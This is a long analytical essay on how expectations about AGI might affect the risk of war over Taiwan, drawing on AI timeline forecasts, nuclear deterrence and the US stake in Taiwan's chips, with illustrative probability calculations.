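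In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts rough odds on the sabotage argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence and, if so, a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, which makes 42% for both. The actions he lists range from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations high above the United States, but do not include an attack on Taiwan. If China chose to attack Taiwan in one of every 20 such cases, the chance of an attack by this route would be about 2%.

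Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. This reverses the closing-window argument, because the war over Taiwan would lead to the attacks on AI.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

The best recent survey of Chinese thinking is the August 2026 CNAS report. It considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it might never be.

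Other accounts from 2026 are similar. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. The journal American Affairs compares this view to treating AI like electricity and considers it perhaps the most influential in China. A country that adopts electricity a few years late loses some growth but not its independence. Anyone who thinks of AI this way is likely to reject the third belief, whatever they think of the first two.

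American Affairs describes a school of Chinese researchers who do want AGI but doubt that larger language models will get there. They put their hopes in robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, an approach mentioned in China's latest five-year plan. Supporters of this approach could believe that AGI is coming and still not worry about how many chips American companies have.

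Spending is consistent with this. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, while Chinese companies were "playing a different game", though they too were rushing to build world-class models. Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so their lower spending on compute only partly reflects what they believe about AGI.

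Some evidence supports the other side. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They would presumably see AGI from an American company the same way, even if the US government had little control over it.

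None of this shows what Xi thinks, since public plans and company strategies can lag behind a leader's private views. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable, partly because American labs are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. But he also thinks widespread doubts about language models could leave Beijing unprepared. A sudden realisation would be more dangerous than a gradual one, since leaders would have less time to look for alternatives to force.

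### The September 2025 hearing

Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* reported on a September 2025 House Oversight Committee hearing where both AGI and Taiwan were discussed. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said current trends suggested that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was "dead on" in his old prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Hammond also warned that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression" by cutting off the supply of chips.

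The article argued that if China's government expected AGI within four years, its growing harassment of Taiwan would look more menacing, and Chinese leaders might accept a depression in return for a lasting advantage in AI. Its only evidence that the government expected this was that Chinese state media increasingly favoured the 2029 date, but state media also report many forecasts that the government never acts on.

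Hammond worries about a future in which the United States builds AGI "but China is the one that puts it in factories" and gets the growth. If Chinese leaders expect that future, they have good reason to let the United States finish building AGI rather than go to war to stop it.

### When an attack would delay AGI

An attack on Taiwan could come too late to delay AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that an invasion would probably delay AGI by years, but only if it happened before enough hardware existed. The title's forecast looks far too confident given the progress since 2023, but the point about hardware still holds.

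A simple calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose half of AI progress comes from more chips and half from better algorithms, roughly the split in the AI 2027 scenario. With no new chips, American progress would continue at half speed, so one year's remaining work would take two years. If chip supplies later resumed their old growth, then

delay = time left before AGI, or half the length of the halt, whichever is shorter

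A war that closed the fabs for four years, as the table assumes, could therefore delay AGI by two years at most. A six-month blockade could delay it by only three months.

| When Beijing expects AGI | Last date for an attack to gain the full two years | Delay from an attack at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of 2025 | None |
| End of 2028 | End of 2026 | 1 year |
| End of 2029 | End of 2027 | 2 years |
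| End of 2035 | End of 2033 | 2 years |

If AGI is very near, Beijing would gain almost nothing by closing Taiwan's fabs. If AGI is due in 2035, Beijing can wait until 2033 and still gain two years, and by then it would have a stronger army and better fabs of its own. American fabs built in the meantime would probably shorten the halt caused by closing Taiwan's, which gives Beijing a small reason to hurry.

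The danger comes from expecting a date in between. A leader who expected AGI at the end of 2029 would have until the end of 2027 to gain the full delay, and would gain less each month after that. Of the dates in the table, the one Hammond endorsed would therefore put the most pressure on Beijing now.

Even then, two years of delay would not prevent American AGI. China would have to catch up in that time while paying for a war and probably facing heavy sanctions. The delay could also be shorter than the formula implies if AI took over much of the work of improving algorithms, though that work also requires chips for experiments.

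Beijing doesn't know which row of the table describes its situation, and experts disagree. In the 2025 Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, which makes the later dates harder to defend.

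Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that this uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous one, because governments can easily misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially powerful, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure. Uncertainty probably discourages an invasion of Taiwan more than it encourages one, because an invasion is such an extreme response. It might do more to encourage spying and cyberattacks, which a government can stop if its fear turns out to be mistaken.

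### AGI forecasts and the political calendar

If AGI were to arrive in 2029, the period in which an attack would gain the most time would end in 2027, the year of the PLA's goal. This is almost certainly a coincidence. William Burns described Xi's instruction in February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release, when few governments were thinking about AGI. But the goal means that China may have more military options just as some AGI forecasts would make using them seem urgent.

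The political calendar gives Beijing reasons to act or wait that don't depend on AI. Xi has a reason to avoid a disaster before the Party Congress in late 2027, since a failed invasion could threaten his position. He might feel freer afterwards. But Taiwan elects a president in January 2028, and a winner friendlier to Beijing would improve the prospects for peaceful unification. The American presidential election follows in November. Beijing might want to act while Trump is still in office if it doubts that he would fight, or it might use the same period to seek concessions through diplomacy.

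If Beijing firmly believed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2029, it would lose more by waiting for the elections. When a new American president took office in January 2029, less than a year would remain, and an attack could delay AGI by no more than that. If Beijing waits for both elections, it is probably not acting on that belief.

### Nuclear weapons and lasting subordination

American AGI could leave China at Washington's mercy only if it overcame China's nuclear weapons. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon sees only two ways to do this: a first strike that destroys them all or a nearly perfect defence.

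A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work without a realistic test, and China could add decoys. A missile shield would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, and China could also deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them in beforehand. Delaney considers a more speculative method, using swarms of tiny drones to block missile launchers, but thinks it could still leave dozens of warheads.

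Economic growth would not solve the problem either. Fearon notes that North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, they might fear American AGI without expecting it to end their rule. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that the military advantages of getting AGI first are easy to overstate, because rival militaries adapt. Beijing could still conclude that American AGI would undermine its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues describe analysts who fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defence possible.

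China's nuclear weapons protect its government better than they protect its claim to Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AGI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers must expose themselves as they advance. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very exposed. China's leaders might therefore fear that AI will make the island impossible to take, even if they don't fear for their government's survival.

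This narrower window seems more plausible than the one in the five beliefs because it doesn't require permanent American dominance or any effect on the fabs. It would probably close slowly. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a new weapon needs factories, production and thousands of decisions about how to use it. Meanwhile, China would be adding AI to its own forces, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

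### Following close behind

Mueller suggests that China could follow a "fast follower" strategy, letting the Americans build AGI first and expecting to make better use of it. Chinese spies would try to collect the results of American research. Under this strategy, attacking Taiwan would be counterproductive because it would slow the work that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

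If China could follow American advances quickly, an American lead would be temporary. Patell and Guest point out that Beijing would then need to trust American restraint only until it caught up.

The strategy depends on having enough chips to run what China copies or steals. Delaney doubts that China could compete with the United States even if it had the same models, because it has so much less compute. The American chip rules of November 2026 made this disadvantage worse. Washington meant the rules to slow Chinese AI, but they also weakened one of Beijing's better reasons to stay calm about American AI.

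### Confidence in China's own rise

The Communist Party expects China to rise, and its deadline for national rejuvenation is two decades after the AGI date discussed at the hearing. Xi would accept the closing-window argument only if he decided that AI was about to reverse that rise.

Leaders sometimes lose confidence in their countries' prospects. China's economy is fragile, and several years of stagnation combined with rapid American progress in AI could make even China's leaders doubt the official story about its future.

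## Whether the AI boom makes the United States more likely to defend Taiwan

China's chance of winning a war over Taiwan depends heavily on whether American forces intervene. AI could therefore affect the risk of war by changing how likely the United States is to intervene, even if Chinese leaders never considered AGI.

Hsiao argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons that are much older than the AI race, whereas the United States needs Taiwan more as its AI industry grows.

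Hsiao's evidence is that even competing American companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI, rely on Taiwanese suppliers. Those suppliers do more than make chips. AMD's Helios system depends on Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision Industries to package and test chips, and on Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec to build servers.

New fabs in Arizona would not replace Taiwan's packaging companies and server builders. Hsiao doubts that Taiwanese investment in the United States will make much difference before the AI contest reaches a decisive stage.

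All this is good evidence of what the United States would lose in a war, but weaker evidence of what it would do. Hsiao acknowledges that American policymakers may not yet have noticed how closely the two issues are connected.

### How a larger stake could deter Beijing

If Beijing thinks Washington has more to lose, it may consider American intervention more likely. Suppose China would have an 80% chance of winning if the United States stayed out and a 20% chance if it fought. If Beijing thinks the probability of intervention is 50%, it would put its overall chance of success at 50%. If it raises its estimate of the probability of intervention to two-thirds, its overall chance of success falls to 40%.

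In the model of Beijing's decision, that lowers the score for attacking by 16 points, as in the earlier example where export controls weakened China's forces. This can be enough to make Beijing wait. In the earlier example where Beijing attacked, attacking scored −15 and waiting −20. With p at 0.4, attacking scores −31.

The real effect could be larger, because the example assumes that US involvement would not change the costs of victory or defeat. RAND estimated in 2016 that a year of severe war with the United States would cost China 25–35% of its economic output.

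The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable. AI can make it unstoppable* argues that if much of the world's AI relied on Taiwan, a threat to the island would give American allies a reason to help defend it too.

Two things limit how much the AI boom can deter China. China has spent decades building forces to keep the American military away from Taiwan, so it probably already expects the United States to intervene, and AI can raise that expectation only so far. Taiwan might also rely too much on its importance to others. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) suggests that faith in the "silicon shield" contributed to the island's low defence spending. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for now, but that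 too little investment in asymmetric defence would be worrying. Asymmetric defence means cheap weapons, such as mines and mobile missiles, that can stop a larger force. If Taiwan bought fewer of them because it trusted in American help, the risk of war would rise again.

### Fighting for fabs that have stopped

Before an attack, Washington has every reason to say it would fight for Taiwan's chip fabs, but Beijing could doubt the threat. An invasion would probably stop chip production, and sending the navy would not restart it, so an American president would have less reason to fight for the fabs once the war had begun.

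Unlike an invasion, a blockade would leave the fabs intact but short of fuel and materials. If American ships got cargo through, production could recover within weeks or months. Dependence on Taiwan's chips therefore makes American intervention more believable against a blockade than against an invasion.

Washington might still fight after the fabs stopped, so that Taiwan could rebuild them under a friendly government. McCallion cites an industry study estimating that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Keeping the fabs out of Chinese hands is a weaker reason to fight, because the United States and its allies could make them useless by withholding machines and parts.

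The United States could also need Taiwan's chips without needing Taiwan to govern itself. A president who cared only about supply might accept an offer from Beijing to keep the chips flowing. The Wall Street Journal opinion article on AI dominance rejects such bargains and objects to treating Taiwan as negotiable, like tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl. Its objection to Chinese control of the chip industry is a reason to defend Taiwan's autonomy as well as its exports, but that reason holds only if Beijing can't be trusted as a supplier.

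### How the same stake could provoke Beijing

The United States has traditionally objected to China taking Taiwan by force, but has not ruled out unification that both sides accept. An American stake in AI could change that position. The Wall Street Journal article, in a passage on the website of the investment firm Cerberus, calls Taiwan's autonomy "a prerequisite for U.S. AI dominance". If Washington adopted that view, it would have reason to oppose even peaceful unification.

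Beijing would then have less to gain by waiting. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for the use of force if peaceful unification becomes impossible, so evidence of permanent separation matters a great deal. In the example with p at 0.4, attacking scores −31 and waiting −20, so Beijing would attack if closer ties between Washington and Taipei lowered the value of waiting by more than 11 points.

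One such tie is Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to build secure supply chains for chips. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* predicts that it will deepen the interdependence of the United States and Taiwan. The initiative's declaration has 25 signatories, but the State Department lists Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant" that supports the principles through a separate joint statement. Arrangements like this let the United States tie its industry more closely to Taiwan's without treating Taiwan as a state.

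Military support presents a similar problem. McCallion argues that announcing new American forces gives Beijing a reason to attack before they arrive. In a policy brief for Brookings, Kavanagh (2026) adds that China could match higher American spending, and the resulting arms race might only increase the risk and cost of war.

Some want Washington to be more explicit about whether it would defend Taiwan. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* argues that Washington should re-examine its policy of ambiguity, which dates from a time when relations with China seemed to be improving. McCallion counts a public promise to defend Taiwan among the moves most likely to provoke Beijing. A promise would probably lower both p and the value of waiting, and nobody knows which would fall further.

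Beijing's past reactions are mildly reassuring. After Washington approved a record $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025, China held live-fire drills around the island but did not attack.

### The case against fighting for chips

McCallion's main objection is that a war would cost far more than the chips are worth, so anyone who finds the loss of the chips unbearable should not accept a war. The industry study estimated that a one-year halt in Taiwan's chip production would cost the world's electronics companies $490 billion in revenue. RAND estimated that a year of severe war would cost the United States 5–10% of its output, or roughly $1.5–3 trillion today.

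The paper came out on 5 October 2022, two days before the broad chip controls and weeks before ChatGPT. Advanced processors were then only 2% of the chip market. Spending on AI has grown so much since that the $490 billion figure is surely too low now. But McCallion's conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, because if the United States intervened and the fighting stopped the fabs anyway, it would lose the chips and pay for the war as well.

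Supporters of deterrence would answer that a successful threat does little harm, because nobody has to carry it out. McCallion doubts the threat would succeed, because Beijing cares more about Taiwan than Washington does and might accept enormous losses, and because the United States has tended to lose simulated wars over the island.

In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) welcomes TSMC's fabs in Arizona but fears they will give America "a sizable economic interest in protecting Taiwan". The investment may come to look like a large bribe for military protection. Goldstein thinks the United States should not risk war with a nuclear-armed and highly motivated China over interests that are marginal to most Americans.

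TSMC's fabs in Arizona may tie the United States more closely to Taiwan, even though they are meant to make it less dependent. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan, so the American fabs would lose much of their ability to upgrade if the island fell. Goldstein's warning is most convincing for the next several years, while the Arizona fabs still rely on that work.

McCallion and Goldstein both write for Defense Priorities, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kavanagh says the costs and risks of defending Taiwan could be justified if its autonomy were of existential importance to the United States. Hass and Blanchette (2026), in *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality*, report on workshops where participants debated the similar question of whether Taiwan's autonomy is a vital American interest or merely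 an important one.

AI could make Taiwan a vital interest for the United States, but only for someone who believes that losing the AI race would be close to losing everything. If AI is an ordinary technology, a year or two without new chips would cause a severe recession in the industry, which would be a poor reason to fight a nuclear power.

### What Washington has said and done

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, made much the same case as Hsiao in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026, calling Taiwan an "indispensable" partner in the AI contest with China. *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI* (China Money Network, 2026) reports the State Department's reply, in which a spokesperson praised Taiwan as America's fourth-largest trading partner and a vibrant democracy, and welcomed TSMC's latest investment in the United States. The remarks were about trade, but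 the US policy of strategic ambiguity would have kept a spokesperson from promising to defend Taiwan anyway.

Other officials have stressed continuity. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that policy towards Taiwan had not changed, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan arms sale under review, not ‘paused’: Rubio* (2026). David Perdue, the ambassador to China, said the same after the September summit and specifically included the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law on supplying the island with arms (The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*). According to Xinhua, Trump kept to the old wording on independence in Shenzhen. None of these statements suggests that AI has made Washington more or less willing to fight.

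Trump's economic demands suggest that he would rather move Taiwan's chip industry than defend it. Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) quotes him as wanting "everybody making chips over in Taiwan" to come to America. He also repeated the accusation that Taiwan stole the industry from the United States. He expects half of chipmaking to be in the United States by 2029, so he may see little reason to fight for the rest.

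Trump's handling of the $14 billion arms package is more worrying for Taiwan. The package includes Patriot missiles and a radar system for the island's planned air defence network. In May he said he was holding the sale "in abeyance and it depends on China". He did not say what he wanted from China, but he had been pressing Beijing to buy more American goods and help put pressure on Iran. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Trump might be realising one of Taiwan's nightmares, in which other countries bargain over the island without including it.

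In September Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel Xi's visit to Washington if the sale went ahead (*Arms, chips and communiqués*, 2026). The visit took place and the sale remained on hold. Perdue said Trump had called arms sales to Taiwan routine and had asked Xi whether China would like to buy American weapons too (Finley, *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*, 2026).

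Congress's part in the delay is unclear. ABC News reported that Congress approved the package in January, but in August the Republican lawmaker Michael McCaul still expected Trump to submit it to Congress soon (Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026)). Lawmakers may have approved it informally in January and then waited for the formal notice, but on either account the decision was Trump's.

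The delay has less alarming explanations. In May, officials were checking whether the United States had enough weapons for its operations against Iran, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). Rubio said in September that Washington had to balance sales against its own needs (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. arms sales to Taiwan a complex issue, still under review*, 2026). An unnamed official told reporters that Washington had become much more likely to split the package into smaller sales, which might get the weapons to Taiwan with less dispute.

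America's AI industry became more dependent on Taiwan during 2026, yet the president was openly willing to bargain over arms sales to the island. Dependence on Taiwan's chips has not automatically made the United States more committed to defending it. But delaying an arms sale is a much smaller decision than abandoning Taiwan during an attack, when share prices would be collapsing and American companies would be running out of chips. From January 2029, a different president will also be the one deciding whether to defend Taiwan.

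Beijing has to guess at all this, and Trump's conduct could easily outweigh the effect of AI. If Chinese leaders lowered their estimate of the chance of American intervention from one-half to one-third, p would rise to 0.6 and attacking would gain 16 points, as many as it lost when they raised the estimate to two-thirds.

### A less likely war could be a larger one

An American stake in Taiwan's chips can make a war over Taiwan less likely but a war between the United States and China more likely. The chance of a US–China war over Taiwan is the chance of any war over the island multiplied by the chance that the United States joins if one starts.

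The table uses invented probabilities for a ten-year period. For economic losses, it uses the $10 trillion estimate for a major war if the United States fights, and $2.6 trillion if the United States stays out and imposes sanctions. McCallion takes the second figure from an internal Chinese report.

| Effect of the American stake in AI | War over Taiwan | United States joins | US–China war | Expected world loss |
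|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 10% | 50% | 5% | $630 billion |
| Deters Beijing a little | 8% | 67% | 5.3% | $600 billion |
| Deters Beijing a lot | 6% | 67% | 4% | $450 billion |
| Provokes Beijing | 11% | 67% | 7.3% | $830 billion |

In the second row, war over Taiwan becomes a fifth less likely, but war between the United States and China becomes slightly more likely. With these numbers, a US–China war becomes less likely only if the chance of any war over Taiwan falls by more than a quarter, to below 7.5%.

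The dollar figures leave out nuclear escalation, which is likely only in the larger war. Someone who worries mainly about nuclear war should therefore need the American stake to deter war much more strongly, before judging it worth the risk, than someone who worries mainly about Taiwan's freedom. Taiwan could be better off with American help even if that help made the war bigger, because the island would probably lose without it.

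## How AI timelines and scenarios account for a Taiwan war

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as AGI. A war that closed Taiwan's fabs would cut off the supply of most new AI chips, so every timeline depends on an assumption about such a war, even if the forecaster never mentions it. Some forecasters assume peace, while others estimate the risk of war and adjust their dates. A few have written scenarios in which the AI race leads Beijing to consider an attack.

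### Forecasts that assume peace

The simplest way to forecast AI is to extend past trends. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. It examined possible limits from electric power, chip production, training data and delays in moving data between chips, but not from war. Epoch AI's more recent figures on chip sales also come from years when Taiwan's fabs were running normally.

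*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast AGI by about 2027 and pointed out that analysts expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan at around the same time. Aschenbrenner thought this would make the period more volatile, but he did not lower his odds of AGI to allow for a war. He also considered it less urgent to bring chipmaking to the United States than to keep data centres there, comparing foreign fabs to uranium deposits abroad and foreign data centres to nuclear weapons stored abroad. That ranking makes sense if the main worry is who controls the finished AI, but less sense if the worry is a war, because data centres cannot keep growing without new chips.

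*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its main chart explicitly assumes no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no significant disruption to supply chains. An invasion of Taiwan would almost certainly violate the last assumption.

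### Forecasts that allow for war

Lifland and Jurkovic also published "all-things-considered" forecasts, which allow for geopolitics, the economy and other factors the models leave out. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed estimates from three of its forecasters. The table gives each forecast's median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder, meaning the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The table's model results come from the more detailed of the study's two models.

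| Forecaster | Median from the model | Median with everything considered |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 |

These delays of one or two years account for more than the risk of war. FutureSearch said in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that it added about a year mainly because governments might intervene, leading labs might stumble, or "geopolitical messes" such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might occur. Lifland later said he had pushed his date back because the model might have flaws he didn't know about. Neither said how much of the delay was for Taiwan.

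*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, estimates the risk of war separately. It lists ten conditions that must all be met for AI to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor by 2043. For example, it gives a 60% chance that researchers find the right algorithms and a 46% chance that industry builds enough chips and power plants. It gives a 70% chance that war does not derail progress, and its example of such a war is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

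Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. If war were impossible, the estimate would rise only to about 0.6%, so it is low almost entirely because of the other nine conditions.

The remaining 30% is their estimate of the chance that a war, over Taiwan or elsewhere, would delay AGI past 2043, not of the chance of war over Taiwan. It also applies to a world that is already close to AGI, which they expected to be more dangerous. They imagined a country such as Russia lashing out because American AGI threatened its exports, military power and standing in the world.

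### Scenarios in which the AI race leads towards war

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Taiwan comes up at three points:

- **Mid-2026.** China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leader decides to pursue AGI and starts merging the country's AI research. Some party members suggest blockading or invading Taiwan to neutralise the West's advantage in chips.
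- **February 2027.** China steals OpenBrain's best model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.
- **August 2027.** AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster and DeepCent's 10 times faster. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Doves would rather try again to steal OpenBrain's technology.

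In the AI 2027 scenario, neither the United States nor China has started a war by September 2027. Beijing considers one because the United States has more compute, which is the closing-window argument, but it keeps choosing options short of war. It first pools its own chips and then turns to spying. It also seeks an arms control treaty, but American diplomats don't take up the offer. The hawks are loudest in August, when AI is already doing most of OpenBrain's research and closing Taiwan's fabs would slow that research much less than it would have earlier.

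*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is weak evidence about how Beijing would behave. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland broadly agreed that many of the scenario's concrete details were individually unlikely, and that he and his coauthors cared more about the overall course of events. The scenario's Taiwan passages describe one way a race could lead towards war but give no probability for it.

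Other scenarios include the war itself. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China had always planned to invade Taiwan but does so in late 2026, a year or two earlier than intended. The United States stays out. TSMC's engineers destroy the company's factory to keep it from the invaders, which ruins China's plan to dominate compute in the short term. No such invasion had taken place by early December 2026.

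### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecast dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding by AI about three to five years later than the group's earlier models did.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was advancing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. They thought the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", had mostly not come true. They said they were not China experts but would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects and made compute a high priority. In the same chapter, party members first suggest attacking Taiwan. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether such talks have taken place, but China seems unlikely to go to war over AGI when it has not yet reorganised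 its AI industry to pursue it.

In November the forecasts shifted to much earlier dates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

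The group has also changed the assumptions behind its dates. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. In August its members admitted that they had not thought much about this and that some of them had been assuming no such slowdowns. They decided to forecast AI progress at the fastest technically feasible pace, which presumably rules out a war that stops the supply of chips. The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This wording is less clear about Taiwan, because a chip shortage caused by a war over unification would slow AI without anyone intending it.

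In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's other major scenario of 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, so it gives little indication of how likely the two countries are to fight.

### The argument that war could come first

The LessWrong essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes most AI forecasts for treating any conflict with China as a conflict about AI. It argues that there is a decent chance of war before either government takes AGI seriously. The essay appeared around the start of 2026, just after the group's new model had moved its dates back.

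Its reasons come from ordinary politics and military planning. China has been building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries. It holds exercises around Taiwan so often that it could quickly turn one into a blockade. Its leaders may see the next few years as their best opportunity, before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country. Xi was 72 and might want to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

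The essay accepts that a model can leave out outside shocks, but argues that forecasters should say when they have done so and estimate how likely the shocks are. It does not predict a war, but it criticises a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI programme.

The essay originally claimed that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected AI's rapid takeoff in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, called this misleading in the comments and posted a graph of how his and Lifland's forecasts had changed. The essay's author apologised and changed the sentence to refer to "some of" the forecasters and to their median dates for superintelligence. The author also acknowledged that a median in the early 2030s leaves about half the probability for earlier dates.

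Another commenter thought the correction hardly mattered. Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave at most about a one-in-four chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2028, so an invasion in 2027 would probably have come before full automation on either forecast.

That reply has become less convincing, because the same forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The essay concedes that its argument matters less to anyone confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030. But a government can be slow to recognise a technology's significance. Even if American AI advances as quickly as the November forecast predicts, Beijing might attack for reasons unrelated to AI.

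The war the essay describes is part of the baseline risk, but it could still delay AGI by years. So evidence that a war would set back AI progress is not evidence that AI progress makes war more likely.

### Adding the risk of war to a forecast

A forecaster who wants to include the war needs three numbers:

- **w** is the chance of war before the date in question.
- **A** is the chance of AGI by that date if there is no war.
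- **B** is the chance of AGI by that date if there is a war.

The combined chance of AGI is then

(1 − w)A + wB

which is the same as A − w(A − B). The second form shows that the war lowers the forecast by its own probability multiplied by the damage it would do.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 3% a year, and that AGI within five years is 50% likely without a war and 30% likely with one. The chance of five years of peace is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance of war. The overall chance of AGI within five years is then 0.86 × 50% + 0.14 × 30%, or about 47%.

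The LessWrong essay takes its real forecast of war from Manifold, a prediction market, which put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at around 37%. Using that figure with the same two chances of AGI gives an answer of about 43%.

Manifold's figure works out to about 11% a year, far above the 3% in the first calculation. The essay's author thought a companion figure, 22% by the end of 2027, was a little too high and had bet against it. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* reports a wider range, 20–50%, from another forecasting site, Metaculus, for some kind of Chinese military intervention by 2035. Over ten years, that would be 2–7% a year.

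A forecast of war also goes out of date as peaceful time passes. If the risk had stayed at 11% a year, the chance of an invasion between December 2026 and the end of 2029 would be about 29%, and the combined chance of AGI would be 44%. But the yearly risk is probably not constant. For example, the US intelligence agencies' finding that China had no plan to invade in 2027 should have lowered the estimate for that year. Warning can come late, however. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* notes that forecasts of Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine began only the previous September.

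B is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on how long the chip shortage would last. The LessWrong essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world chip production could stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A commenter pointed out that the second estimate dates from 2022, before TSMC's Arizona fab was running.

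B also depends on when the war starts. A war in the first of the five years might cut the chance of AGI to 15%, while one in the last year might leave it at 45%, because most of the chips would already be in place. If the war were equally likely to start in any of the five years, the average would be 30%.

Smaller conflicts need their own values of w and B. Manifold's 37% appears to exclude blockades, which are probably more likely than an invasion but would do less damage if they were short. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an invasion that would lower the chance of AGI from 50% to 30%, and a separate 20% chance of a blockade that would lower it to 45%. The invasion risk lowers the forecast by 2 percentage points and the blockade risk lowers it by 1, which again leaves 47%.

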